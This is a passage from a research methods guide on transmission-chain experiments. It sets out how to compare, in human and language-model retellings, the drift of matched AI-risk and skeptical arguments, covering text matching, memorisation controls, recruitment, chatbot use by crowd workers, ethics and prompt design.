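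The two texts should make different arguments but be as similar as possible in everything else that could affect a retelling. A researcher can match the first three features below by examining the texts, but the other three depend on readers and need a pilot test.

| Feature | How to measure it | The pair above |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words | 119 each |
| Number of premises | Units of each type | Four premises, two conditions, three qualifiers and one conclusion each |
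| Readability | Sentence length and a standard formula | Sentences of 22, 18, 23, 28 and 28 words in both; both at about US grade 13 on the Flesch–Kincaid scale |
| Certainty | Readers' ratings of how strongly the text supports its conclusion | Equivalent qualifiers in both; ratings needed |
| Vividness | Readers' ratings | No characters, scenes or numbers in either; ratings needed |
| Familiarity | Readers' reports of having met the argument before; a memory test for models | Unknown |

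Certainty is the hardest of these to match, because the two sides often make different kinds of claim. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5%, for example, is compatible with the mild skeptical conclusion that catastrophe is unlikely. If one text ended with "could" and the other with "unlikely", readers' ratings of certainty would be hard to compare. Both texts therefore end with "probably", which makes the risk conclusion stronger than Carlsmith's and weaker than MIRI's. An assertive version of each text, with "all" instead of "most", "always" instead of "usually", and no "probably", could be used to test whether retellings move towards a moderate strength.

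Both texts deliberately open with the same sentence. If retellers keep it more often in one argument than in the other, the difference must come from the sentences around it.

Each argument also leaves a premise unstated. The risk argument works only if training produces the wrong goals at least sometimes, and the skeptical argument works only if firms use their power to restrict the systems. This is normal. In *Why They Disagree*, 76% of conclusions rested on an argument with at least one implicit premise. The researcher should write these premises down in advance, so that coders can tell whether a reteller has filled a gap in the argument or added a new claim.

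One pair of texts can't represent everything either side argues, so researchers need several pairs and should treat them in the analysis as a sample of possible texts.

### Separating the side from the style

Someone who compared a parable from Yudkowsky and Soares's book with Narayanan and Kapoor's one-paragraph thesis would be comparing a vivid risk argument with an abstract skeptical one. If the parable survived retelling better, the reason could be its conclusion or its style. The remedy is to write each argument in both styles and assign retellers at random to one of the four texts. Here is the fourth sentence of each, at 28 words in every version:

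| | Abstract | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Risk argument | If these systems become much better than people at strategy and persuasion, their operators would usually be unable to regain control of one that had the wrong goals. | If these systems can outwit and sweet-talk their engineers, those engineers would usually find the passwords changed and the doors locked when one with the wrong goals escaped. |
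| Skeptical argument | If these firms can still restrict the systems and switch them off, they would usually be able to correct a dangerous mistake before the damage became too great. | If the night shift can still lock the controls and pull the plug, they would usually stop a dangerous mistake at one smoking machine before the factory burned. |

Suppose, for illustration, that the strength of the four arguments changes as follows over a chain:

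| | Abstract | Vivid |
|---|---|---|
| Risk argument | +0.4 | +1.6 |
| Skeptical argument | 0.0 | +1.2 |

Vividness adds 1.2 points on both sides. Within either style, the risk argument gains 0.4 points more than the skeptical one. A researcher who compared only the vivid risk argument with the abstract skeptical one would find a difference of 1.6 points and attribute all of it to the side, when three quarters of it comes from the style. The full design would also show whether vividness added much more to one side than to the other.

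*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment with a similar layout. Participants read about one of two types of AI system, in language that either did or didn't treat the system like a person. The researchers added a fifth group, who read articles about severe, large-scale risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could detectably change people's views. A chain study could include the same kind of check by adding some retellings that the researcher has deliberately hardened. If coders don't notice the hardening in those, their finding no drift in the other retellings is only weak evidence that there was none.

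### Arguments that retellers already know

A person or model that already knows a famous argument can retell it accurately while taking little from the source text. Researchers can detect this by changing one premise in the source and checking whether the original premise reappears in the retelling.

Research on puzzles suggests that language models often respond to the familiar version of a text instead of the one they are given. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 well-known riddles to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered 84.9% of the original riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones.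 The 100 human participants answered 50.5% of the originals and 80.5% of the altered ones correctly.

To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked for the rest word for word. Models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more often it solved the original and the less often it solved the altered version. The same completion test would show whether a model has memorized a published excerpt. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) found similar errors in eleven models, which confidently gave remembered solutions that no longer fitted the puzzle.

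The models in the riddle study weren't using extended reasoning, but reasoning doesn't always help. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives the example of a classic puzzle about breeding rabbits, altered so that the rabbits are "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly answered that the population stays the same. A reasoning model read the phrase as "temporarily infertile" and applied the familiar growth pattern. That kind of substitution would badly distort an argument that depends on one unusual condition.

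In the matched pair, the researcher could make these changes:

- In the risk argument, "stop people from switching it off" becomes "stop people from copying it".
- In the skeptical argument, "the firms that deploy these systems" becomes "the firms that insure these systems".

Neither text gives the original detail anywhere else. If a retelling of the altered risk argument mentions shutdown, the reteller probably brought it from outside the text. But retellers may also change a detail because it seems odd, whether or not they know the argument. Insurers don't usually decide which machines a system can control, so someone could use common sense to "correct" that sentence.

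A third version, which keeps the altered argument's logic but changes its setting, helps to separate memory from common sense. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) used 97 altered puzzles and had models rewrite each one this way. If a model fails the altered puzzle but solves the rewritten one, that suggests it is relying on memory of the original text. For the risk argument, the rewritten version could be about engineered microbes that spread through a water system and stop people from copying them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 retellings of the altered AI argument mention shutdown, but only 5 of 100 retellings of the microbe version do. The gap of 25 percentage points would be an estimate of how much retellers rely on what they already know about AI arguments.

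Solving a puzzle is a different task from retelling a text, and a model that has the text in front of it may copy the altered premise correctly. Models also vary. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost much less accuracy on the altered riddles than the other eight models did. Researchers should therefore run this control on every model they use. They should also run it on people, because someone who has heard a dozen podcasts about AI risk and is writing from memory may be more likely than a model to put the shutdown premise back.

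### One argument at a time, or both together

Most chains should start from a single argument, since that gives the cleanest measure of how it changes. But news stories often present both sides, so some chains should start from a text that contains two opposing arguments, where retellers can drop one in favor of the other.

The combined text has 216 words, with the shared first sentence included only once, and people may drop more from a longer text whatever it contains. To control for length, other retellers should get each argument alongside 97 words on an unrelated subject, such as the history of container shipping. If retellers keep six units of the skeptical argument when it appears with the shipping passage but four when it appears with the risk argument, the difference of two units is the effect of the rival argument beyond that of length. Half of the combined texts should begin with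 the risk argument and half with the skeptical one, because position may also affect what people remember. Coders should leave out the shared sentence when they compare the two sides, since they couldn't tell which argument it came from.

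## Running chains with people

Once the source texts are ready, a researcher has to decide who will retell them, what instructions to give, and what to do when something goes wrong. Jagiello and Hills's experiment on nuclear energy and food additives includes most of the stages that a study of AI risk arguments would need.

### An example with a fork

Jagiello and Hills recruited 154 people, mostly in their early twenties, through social media groups and around the universities of Warwick and Luxembourg. Participants had a chance to win a £20 voucher. They first used sliders to rate how much they knew about their topic, how much a local nuclear plant or a national rise in food additives would concern them, and how dangerous they considered the topic.

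There were 14 chains, seven on each topic, with eight positions each. The first person in each chain read four documents about the topic's dangers and advantages, then wrote a message for the next person. The two sets of documents had almost the same length (1,521 and 1,507 words) and reading time, and the same balance of positive and negative statements. The next four people each read only the previous message. Each chain split in two at position six, where both people read the previous message but only one also read the original documents. Both branches continued to position eight, so the study needed 154 people rather than 112. Everyone rated the danger again after writing.

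The experimenter, who knew the hypothesis, counted the positive and negative statements in every message. Five helpers who didn't know the hypothesis split a second count between them. Cronbach's alpha, which here measures how closely the two sets of counts rose and fell together, was 0.96 for negative statements and 0.97 for positive ones. Both values are high, but alpha would be just as high if one set of counts had included an extra negative statement for every message. The counts could also match even if the coders had picked out different statements.

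The main results were:

- The share of negative statements was higher from position five onwards than in the first four positions. Over the whole chain it averaged 74% for nuclear energy and 65% for food additives.
- Ratings of danger rose by an average of 13 points out of 100. Nobody gave two ratings without reading and writing in between, so part of the rise may come from the repeated question.
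- People who received more negative messages wrote more negative ones. People who said they knew more about the topic wrote less negative ones.
- At the fork, the distortion rate was 20% for people who saw the documents again and 61% for those who didn't. But their messages were not significantly less negative.

Jagiello and Hills concluded that going back to balanced information doesn't remove the bias. The evidence for that is thin, because the comparison for each topic uses seven messages per branch.

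The fork is worth copying in a study of AI arguments because it would show whether a reteller who goes back to the source text restores its lost conditions and qualifiers. In the other branch, the sixth person should read an unrelated passage of the same length, so that the branches differ in what that person reads but not in how much.

### Whom to recruit

Members of the public are easy to recruit and do most everyday retelling. AI researchers are scarce, and many already know the arguments, so they may rely more on prior knowledge when they retell a text. But researchers often do the first retelling, when they explain a paper to a journalist or post about it.

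Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave their online workers a quiz on each medical topic. Among workers who summarized the original abstract, the best-scoring quarter lost significantly fewer facts than the worst-scoring quarter, but the difference was not significant among workers who summarized someone else's summary. If the same is true of AI arguments, expertise matters most at the first step. A researcher who can recruit only 20 AI specialists should therefore have each of them start a chain, have members of the public start another 20, and fill all the later positions with members of the public.

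The recruitment platform matters too. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) surveyed 250 people in the summer of 2025 and estimated that under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform for research studies, had used a language model to write their answers, compared with over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Supervised sessions on a campus would reduce language model use further, but the participants would mostly be students.

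Nobody should take part twice. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues let workers return to the same abstract at a different step after 36 hours, but someone who has read a full argument may well need longer than that to forget a premise missing from a later retelling.

### Measuring attitudes and trust first

People can retell identical facts differently because of what they already think of the subject or the source. *What People Tell Other People About New Technologies* (Hoeken and Strick, 2021) tested this with two ways of making food last longer. In a pretest, people liked high-pressure pasteurization and disliked irradiation with gamma rays. Participants then read a text about one of the two methods, which listed the same three benefits and three risks for either method. The text named as its source either the Dutch food safety authority, which people trusted, or Nestlé, which they trusted less.

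In the first experiment, with 223 participants, people passed on an average of 1.6 of the three risks for irradiation and 1.1 for pasteurization. The source made no difference. The second experiment had 210 older participants, and its text called the organization a strong proponent of the technology. The number of risks passed on didn't depend on the technology, perhaps because only a fifth of participants mentioned any. But messages were more positive about pasteurization than about irradiation, and more positive when the proponent was the food authority. These effects were small and were measured after a single retelling.

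A text about AI could easily produce similar effects. Readers may dismiss a warning from an AI company's employee as marketing and reassurance from the same person as self-interest. The simplest solution is to present the source texts without an author. A researcher who wants to study trust can add an author description, such as "a university researcher" or "an employee of an AI company", and assign it at random.

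Before they see the text, participants should rate how likely they think an AI catastrophe is, how worried they are about it, and how far they trust universities, AI companies and campaign groups. They should also take a short quiz on AI, since people can misjudge their own knowledge. These questions could reveal what the study is about. Hoeken and Strick reduced this risk by having participants rate six organizations and four technologies, though only one of each appeared in the text. Researchers could also ask the questions several days earlier, although some participants won't come back.

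### Recall or text in view

Someone who tells a friend about a podcast works from memory, while a journalist or blogger usually has the text open. Researchers should choose between these tasks according to which kind of retelling they want to draw conclusions about.

If participants can see the text while they retell it, forgetting can't explain a missing qualifier, so they must have left it out or misread it. But they can also copy the text. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues prevented copying by requiring a shorter summary at every step, which is why they needed a control group. They decided against having people write from memory, partly because participants could photograph the screen.

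If participants retell a text from memory, researchers must also decide how long they wait before retelling it. In *From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022), participants retold a story on a new screen as soon as they were ready. Hoeken and Strick had participants judge how moving and funny 12 short texts were between reading and retelling, to make word-for-word reproduction harder. Bartlett waited 15 to 30 minutes. A delay of a day or more would be closer to ordinary life, but a chain of eight people would then take more than a week, and more of them would drop out.

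For the main comparison, a reasonable compromise is to have participants retell the text from memory after a filler task of about five minutes. The filler task should have nothing to do with technology or danger. A smaller set of chains in which participants can see the text while retelling it would show how much of the loss is due to forgetting.

### "Tell a friend" or "be accurate"

Asking people to retell a text accurately measures what they can reproduce, while asking them to tell a friend measures what they think is worth saying. The published plan *Does prestige bias influence the recall and transmission of COVID-19-related information?* gives participants ten minutes to write down what they remember as accurately as possible, then another ten to pass the information on to someone else. Comparing the two texts is useful, but writing the first is also practice for the second. Randomly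 assigning each chain to one instruction avoids this. Wording also matters for language models, whose retellings in *The PIMMUR Principles* lost meaning faster without the phrase "as accurately as possible".

The instruction should specify the same imagined friend for both arguments. In ten experiments with 11,000 participants, described by Knowledge at Wharton, Shiri Melumad and two colleagues found that news became more negative and more opinionated as people retold it, especially when they believed they knew more about the subject than their audience. A friend "who hasn't heard about this" may therefore get a more opinionated version than a friend "who follows AI closely".

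Prompts that list topics to cover are a bad idea here. In their first experiment, Hoeken and Strick asked participants who had read about a technology what it was, what benefits it had and whether it had disadvantages. People mentioned about three of the six benefits and risks. In the second, participants answered an imaginary acquaintance who had heard of the technology and asked whether they knew more about it. They mentioned about one, and 38% mentioned none. The experiments also differed in their participants and texts, so the prompt may not explain the whole gap. Still, a question such as "What are the dangers?" would help a risk argument more than a skeptical one. A neutral prompt would be "Tell a friend who hasn't read it what this text said. Use your own words."

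### Paying for accuracy

A bonus for accuracy gives participants a reason to try, which helps separate what people can't pass on from what they don't bother to pass on. But hardly anyone outside a laboratory is paid to retell things accurately, and the bonus might tempt participants to photograph the text.

Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, found that paying people to retell forecasts faithfully didn't stop them from losing most of the information about how reliable the forecasts were, which is the kind that matters most for AI arguments. Participants listened to forecasts about house prices and a retailer's revenue, then passed them on in voice messages. One in ten could win $20, with better odds if their message changed listeners' beliefs about as much as the original did. Judging by what listeners believed afterwards, retelling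 removed about a third of the information about what the forecast predicted and about 90% of the information about its reliability. When a different bonus explicitly rewarded passing on both kinds of information equally, the losses were still about 30% and 70%, respectively.

When Graeber and colleagues asked afterwards, the participants knew how reliable the forecast was about as well as people who had just heard it. They had left out the reliability because it hadn't come to mind while they were speaking. A reminder on the recording screen to mention both the prediction and its reliability eliminated the gap.

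Given this finding, an instruction such as "make sure you say how certain the writer is" would probably preserve the qualifiers whose loss the researcher wants to measure. Participants in the main chains should therefore receive a flat fee and no reminder. A separate set of chains with the reminder would test a simple remedy that editors and teachers could use.

### Writing or speech

Graeber and colleagues chose voice messages because most everyday retelling is spoken and people have less time to plan when they speak. Speech also carries tone and hesitation, which listeners may use to judge how sure the speaker is. In their data, though, the number of hesitations didn't depend on how reliable the original forecast was or affect how reliable listeners thought it was.

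Writing is cheaper, needs no transcription and resembles posts, emails and articles, but it leaves out the listener. Hoeken and Strick point out that a real conversational partner may ask about drawbacks and get a more balanced account, and that speakers adjust their tone to what they think the other person believes. The open conversations in the triclosan experiment included all of this, but gave the researchers much less control.

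Writing suits the main chains because a qualifier in an AI argument is often a single word, and a transcription error that turns "can't" into "can" would look like drift. If there are also spoken chains, the next participant should hear the recording rather than read a transcript, and someone should check each transcript against its recording before coding.

### Chain length and handing over

Acerbi used chains of three people, the COVID-19 plan has four, Jagiello and Hills used eight, and the triclosan chains had up to ten in the analysis. Longer chains can reveal an attractor, but a short source text may lose all its content before the chain ends. In Jagiello and Hills's chains, a statement had a 35% to 37% chance of disappearing at each step. At that rate, a ten-unit argument would have between two and three units left after three steps and about one after five. Five steps is a sensible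 default for the matched pair, and a pilot can show whether any content survives long enough to justify more steps.

Software can pass each text from one participant to the next. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) used the program PsyNet to coordinate hundreds of participants, along with AI agents, in a study of story writing. Researchers need to decide three details whichever software they use.

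- **Corrections.** The COVID-19 plan has a researcher correct spelling and grammar before each handover. For AI arguments it is safer to correct only obvious spelling mistakes, because a grammatical repair can change what a condition applies to.
- **Labels.** Everyone after the first position should see the same sentence, such as "Another participant wrote this text". Otherwise some will assume that an expert wrote it.
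- **Timing.** Jagiello and Hills finished each position in all 14 chains before they opened the next. In such a design, later positions are also later dates. If a frightening story about AI breaks between the third and fourth sessions, the change will look like an effect of retelling. Starting a few chains of each argument every day spreads such events over all the positions.

### Retelling is not sharing

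Acerbi tested whether the details that help a story survive a chain also make people choose to share it. Each of the three short stories had two versions that differed in one detail. In the story about a hospital outbreak, for example, the disease came either from contaminated feces in the toilets or from one person touching another. In the first experiment, 1,080 people retold the stories in three-person chains. In the second, 1,200 others read the original stories and said whether they would share them, either with friends or anonymously.

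| Detail added to the story | Retelling | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | More of the story survived | People were more willing to share it |
| Threatening | More of the story survived | No significant difference |
| Disgusting | No significant difference | No difference with friends; less willing anonymously |

The threat result is the most relevant to AI because it suggests that a risk argument might survive well in a chain even if people are no more eager to post it than a duller one. One story about a threat isn't enough to establish this, and participants only said what they would do. The estimated effect of the threat on sharing was also positive, but too uncertain to count as a finding.

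A study of AI risk arguments can record both how a person retells an argument and whether that person would have chosen to pass it on. Researchers can ask participants, only after the retelling, whether they would have mentioned the text to anyone. The chain continues whatever they answer, so the researchers can compare the retellings of people who would have passed the argument on with the retellings of those who would not.

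### Rules for bad retellings

A bad answer spoils only one data point in a survey, but in a chain it can affect every later retelling. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined keystrokes from 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025 and found that about 9% had submitted text they couldn't have typed, despite measures to deter them. If each person has an independent 9% chance of doing so, we should expect this in about 38% of five-person chains and 53% of eight-person chains.

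Undetected chatbot use would also bias the result by making human retellings seem more faithful, and human chains more alike, than they really are. *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* reused the summarizing task from Horta Ribeiro and colleagues and estimated that about a third of 161 Prolific workers had a model do it. The summaries that a classifier labeled as machine-written kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for the rest, and resembled one another more.

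Prevention reduces model use but doesn't eliminate it. In the same work, a direct request not to use a model, combined with showing the text as an image, cut estimated use from 28% to 16%. Chatbots now read images easily, so that obstacle is weaker. Workers who received the request also kept fewer keywords, perhaps because they avoided the original wording. Blocking copy and paste removes one of the best signs of cheating, and Xu and Malkin found that it lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk. It is better to make the request, leave pasting enabled and record keystrokes with the participant's consent, although the log won't show whether someone is retyping a chatbot's answer from a phone.

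Researchers don't agree on what to do with suspicious text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, and 44 had noticed it in their own data. Of these, 57% had excluded the text, 27% had kept it with a label and 14% had kept it without special treatment. Some had done more than one of these. A researcher who already knows the results could choose the treatment that gives the result they want. The following rules leave less room for that. Their thresholds are illustrative, and a pilot should set the real ones.

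| Problem | Rule written down before the study |
|---|---|
| Possible chatbot text | If the log shows a paste, or fewer than 80 keystrokes per 100 characters, two people who don't know which argument the participant read inspect it. If both conclude that the participant didn't type the text, a new participant retells the same version. |
| Empty or irrelevant text | Replace the participant if nothing in the retelling concerns the subject of the text. Keep anything else, however short or wrong. |
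| Copied text | Replace the participant if 30 or more consecutive words match the version they read. No sentence in the matched pair is that long. |
| Dropout | After 24 hours, give the same version to someone else. After three failed attempts, end the chain and keep the completed steps. |
| Problem discovered late | Go back to the last sound version and restart from there. Report the abandoned steps separately. |

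The second rule is deliberately lenient. Acerbi replaced people who wrote nothing or something like "I could not read the story", and Hoeken and Strick excluded 19 of their 223 participants, most of whom had written about technology in general. Graeber and colleagues planned to drop the shortest 5% of recordings. Their rule doesn't suit a chain, because nobody knows which retellings are the shortest until everyone has finished. It could also remove a genuine short retelling, such as "AI will probably take over", which the study needs to record.

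The researcher should check each retelling before passing it on and report replacements and dropouts separately for the two arguments. If worried people drop out more often while retelling the risk argument, the people who remain will be calmer, and that alone may make the argument seem to grow less alarming as it is retold.

### Consent, distress and debriefing

Some participants will read that humanity may permanently lose control of its future, and a few may find that upsetting. The consent form should mention that the text could discuss a global catastrophe, may have been written by other participants, and may contain errors. These statements are true and don't reveal the hypothesis. People should be able to stop at any point with full pay. The form should also disclose keystroke logging, as Xu and Malkin's did. They paid everyone, including those they suspected of using a chatbot, which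 is fair because the signs of cheating are unreliable.

When researchers deliberately alter an argument, the people who approved the source text should also agree to the altered version, and their names should never appear on it. Researchers should take the same precautions with skeptical texts, because a participant could leave with unjustified reassurance as easily as with unjustified fear.

The debriefing should come immediately after the retelling, and people who drop out should receive it by message. In Jagiello and Hills's fork, people who saw the original documents again made fewer errors but wrote messages that were about as negative, which suggests that handing over the documents isn't enough. A good debriefing therefore includes the source text, states exactly what the researcher or earlier participants changed, and adds the opposing argument at the same length. Graeber and colleagues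 similarly told participants at the end that others had heard forecasts with the opposite conclusion.

Participants can then rate their worry again, and once more a week later. Not every rating has to return to its starting point, because an accurate argument can change someone's mind for good reasons. But if people who read an altered text remain more worried, or more reassured, than people who read the original, the debriefing has failed. The researcher should pause the study and rewrite the debriefing before recruiting anyone else.

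## Running chains with language models

A researcher can run a chain of language models in minutes, at little cost and with no participants dropping out. Model chains are also worth studying for their own sake, since a chatbot's summary may be the only version of an argument that a reader sees. But the results depend heavily on the model and the instruction, so a study that uses only one of each is weak evidence about language models in general.

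### The loop

A short program builds the chain by repeating four steps:

1. Open a new call to the model, with no memory of earlier calls.
2. Send a fixed instruction, followed by the current text.
3. Save the model's reply without editing it.
4. Make that reply the current text and start again.

In symbols:

sₜ₊₁ ~ T(sₜ | C)

Here sₜ is the text after t steps, C is the instruction and T is the model. The symbol ~ means that the next text is drawn at random from the replies the model could give. The model receives only sₜ and C, so a condition that has disappeared from the text can return only if the model infers it from what remains or supplies it from training. Web search and any feature that carries information between conversations should be off so that the model receives nothing else.

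The researcher should record:

- **The exact model version.** "ChatGPT" or "Gemini" is not enough, because developers replace the models behind those names.
- **The settings.** These include the temperature, the amount of reasoning and the maximum length of a reply.
- **The full prompt.** This includes any background instructions that the software sends along with it.
- **Every output, with its date.** Refusals and replies that break off halfway belong in the record too.

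Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At a temperature of 0, chains from the same source text would be almost identical, so a hundred of them would provide little more information than one. A low temperature also doesn't guarantee a faithful retelling. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), five models rewrote scientific and medical sentences. The models changed the certainty of the original 9% to 20% more often at temperature 0 than at the usual setting, mostly by making the sentences sound more certain.

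### Early chains with ChatGPT

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT material from five earlier experiments with people. They ran five chains of three steps for each experiment. Like the people in those experiments, the model kept more of the stereotypical, negative, social, threatening and biologically counterintuitive details than of other details. When it retold a report on a running shoe, threats such as a strap that could sprain an ankle lasted longer than complaints such as a smelly fabric. The model also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively, such as a man taking an old woman's bag in one story.

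The result gave some reason to expect alarming arguments to survive retelling by models, but it is now mainly of historical interest. The model is long obsolete, and it was prompted to shorten the story and allowed to leave things out. Acerbi and Stubbersfield warned that the findings might not extend to other models and that nobody could predict how a small change to the prompt would affect them. They also found that most of the change happened in the first retelling, so a single summary would have revealed the same biases.

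### One model, one prompt and a hundred steps

In *Lost Before Translation*, Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara used one method to study facts, certainty and opposing arguments. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps for each condition, using Gemini 3.0 Flash at a temperature of 1. In the prompt, they told the model that it had received the information from an AI agent, then gave this instruction: "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."

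**Facts.** About two thirds of the 26 tracked items in the library story disappeared within the first 20 steps, and few disappeared after that. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50. The City Council's name survived in half of the chains and the vote count in 30%. Percentages and quotations, like the hedges, mostly disappeared within three steps.

**Certainty.** The ten sweetener texts started out ranging from "tentative observation" to "mathematical fact", and all ended near 4.4 on the 10-point certainty scale. The four most hedged texts gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the five most assertive lost between 1.3 and 2.6. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the texts as identical in factual content, but the most extreme one also claims that sweeteners have eliminated the need for sugar, so some of its fall may come from dropping that claim. Ghafouri and Ferrara also scored certainty only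 at every tenth step, so the results don't show what happened in the first nine, which matter most for everyday retelling.

**Arguments.** The texts about apartment buildings and the campus speaker each contained four arguments, with one strong and one weak argument on each side. A strong argument here is one that comes to mind easily and that people find persuasive. Ghafouri and Ferrara chose the arguments using earlier research on public opinion and checked their strength with a model judge. When all four arguments shared a text, the strong ones had an average final fidelity of 0.25 and the weak ones 0.14. When each argument had a chain to itself, the strong ones led by only 0.04 on housing and trailed by 0.02 on the campus speaker. Four of the eight arguments show the pattern:

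| Argument | Strength | Final fidelity alone | Final fidelity with three others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free speech | Strong | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Physical safety | Strong | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Environmental benefits of apartments | Weak | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| The university's reputation | Weak | 0.38 | 0.15 |

Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that competition favors the arguments people find persuasive. But in both texts, the strong arguments came first and third and the weak ones second and fourth, so position could account for some of the gap. Across all eight arguments, the weak ones lost an average of 15 percentage points under competition and the strong ones lost 3. With so few arguments, that difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

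The scoring is another weakness. Each argument had eight keywords or phrases, such as "housing costs", "supply" and "affordability", and fidelity was the share that appeared in the final text. A retelling that said "people on low wages could find a home" would get no credit for those three. A retelling that denied any effect on supply or affordability would still get credit for two. Neighboring arguments may also have supplied some keywords, which could help explain why the free speech argument scored higher alongside other arguments than alone. Keyword scoring would be a severe problem for AI arguments, because "AI will take control" and "AI will not take control" contain the same keywords.

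Another text described three perspectives on data privacy. On average, fewer than one of the three remained, and the share of texts that acknowledged a trade-off fell from 100% to 59%. The retellings tended to replace "some people argue" with an impersonal framework of principles or pillars. A text about two camps that disagree about AI could similarly become a list of considerations attributed to no one.

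The study was also limited to one main prompt and one model, which Google has since followed with several newer versions. All 100 library chains began from the same story, so they give a precise estimate for that story but little information about others. The study included no human chains from the same texts, so it can't show whether people would have done better or worse. Ghafouri and Ferrara acknowledge that other models and prompts might behave differently, though they expect the general patterns to hold.

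### How the instruction changes the result

Asking a model for "the important parts" at each of a hundred steps means asking it to leave things out each time. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instead had models pass on work briefs containing 12 facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, with an instruction to reissue the complete brief at each step. After six steps, a strong commercial model still had at least 97% of the facts in each of the five formats tested. It kept all of them when told to convey every fact and keep names and numbers word for word. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters kept between 61% and 82%, depending on the format. A long chain therefore doesn't have to lose much, at least when the content is a list of definite facts.

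Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. In some of the small model's chains, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third step, and the wrong name was still there at the sixth step in 83% to 100% of those chains. If the first model in a chain changes "might" to "will", later models that copy accurately may pass on "will".

*The PIMMUR Principles* uses a telephone-game experiment to isolate the effect of a few words in the prompt. It repeats an earlier study with the model gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and compares three prompts. For each prompt, the researchers ran five chains of 15 steps on each of 20 source texts, or 100 chains in total. All three prompts included the instruction to pass the message to the next participant "in your own words". The original prompt added "as accurately as possible", the second added nothing, and the third added "as inaccurately as possible".

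When the prompt didn't ask for accuracy, similarity to the source text fell by an estimated 0.011 more per step, or roughly 0.15 more by the end of the chain, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. The researchers conclude that the high fidelity in the original study came from its prompt. They report no significant difference between the neutral prompt and the request for inaccuracy, but the p-value was 0.079, so this is weak evidence that the two have the same effect. The similarity score is also a coarse measure for arguments, since it may barely change when a text loses the word "probably".

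### Steering and recognition

The name PIMMUR comes from six requirements for using models to simulate human groups: profile, interaction, memory, minimal control, unawareness and realism. Two of them apply directly to writing prompts.

**Minimal control** means that the prompt shouldn't produce the result by itself. An instruction is steering the model if the experiment would still run without it but the reported effect would probably disappear. For example, a study that claims models are naturally faithful shouldn't ask them to retell a text "as accurately as possible", and a study that claims they naturally leave things out shouldn't ask them to "share the important parts".

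**Unawareness** means the model shouldn't be able to tell which experiment it is in. In one study the researchers repeated, models had to decide whether to like or dislike one another. The prompt made it easy to recognize a theory of social balance, according to which the enemy of my enemy is my friend. Some models cited the theory in their reasoning. When the researchers redesigned the experiment to hide the theory, the share of groups that fitted it fell from 61% to 34%.

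One audit covered 576 simulations from 350 papers. Six models flagged an average of 50.6% of the prompts for steering and correctly identified the experiment in 65.2% of cases. An earlier review of 39 papers with older models found a recognition rate of 50.8%. Newer models may therefore be better at recognizing experiments, although the two reviews covered different sets of papers.

A researcher can run both checks before starting a chain. To test recognition, they send a model the prompt and source text, then tell it to forget the instructions and say what the study is about. This has to happen outside the chain. A correct guess is a good reason to simplify the prompt, though it doesn't prove that the model would have thought about the experiment without being asked. To test for steering, they give another model the prompt and the hypothesis and ask whether the prompt encourages the predicted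 result. A person should check the answer, because the six models agreed only moderately with human verdicts on steering (an average Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level).

These rules apply to claims about people. The researchers exempt studies of how models behave and allow a prompt to specify the factor under study. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot changes an AI risk argument when writing a news story can ask it to write one, but would need data from journalists to claim that they make the same changes. The basic loop also fails the memory requirement, because the model can see the text it is rephrasing, while most people retell an argument from memory.

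### Four prompts for AI arguments

The following prompts cover common kinds of retelling. Each is followed by "Reply with the new text only" so that a phrase such as "Sure, here's a summary" doesn't become part of the next model's input.

| Task | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Neutral relay | Pass this text on in your own words. |
| Summary | Summarize this text in about 60 words. |
| Explanation to a friend | Tell a friend who hasn't read it what this text said. Use your own words. |
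| News paragraph | Write one paragraph for a general newspaper reporting what this text says. |

The relay prompt mentions neither accuracy nor importance. The summary prompt cuts each matched 119-word source text roughly in half at the first step. After that the length should stay about the same, so any further losses come mainly from rewriting. The third prompt is the one recommended for people, so model and human chains can be compared directly.

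The news prompt is there because genre can have a large effect. Belem and colleagues asked five models either to paraphrase a scientific finding or to report it as if for *The New York Times*, then measured how often the certainty of the sentence changed.

| Model | Paraphrase | News |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% |
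| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% |

Claude and Gemini often wrote in the style of science journalism, with openings such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered". This style alone could make both risk arguments and skeptical arguments sound more certain.

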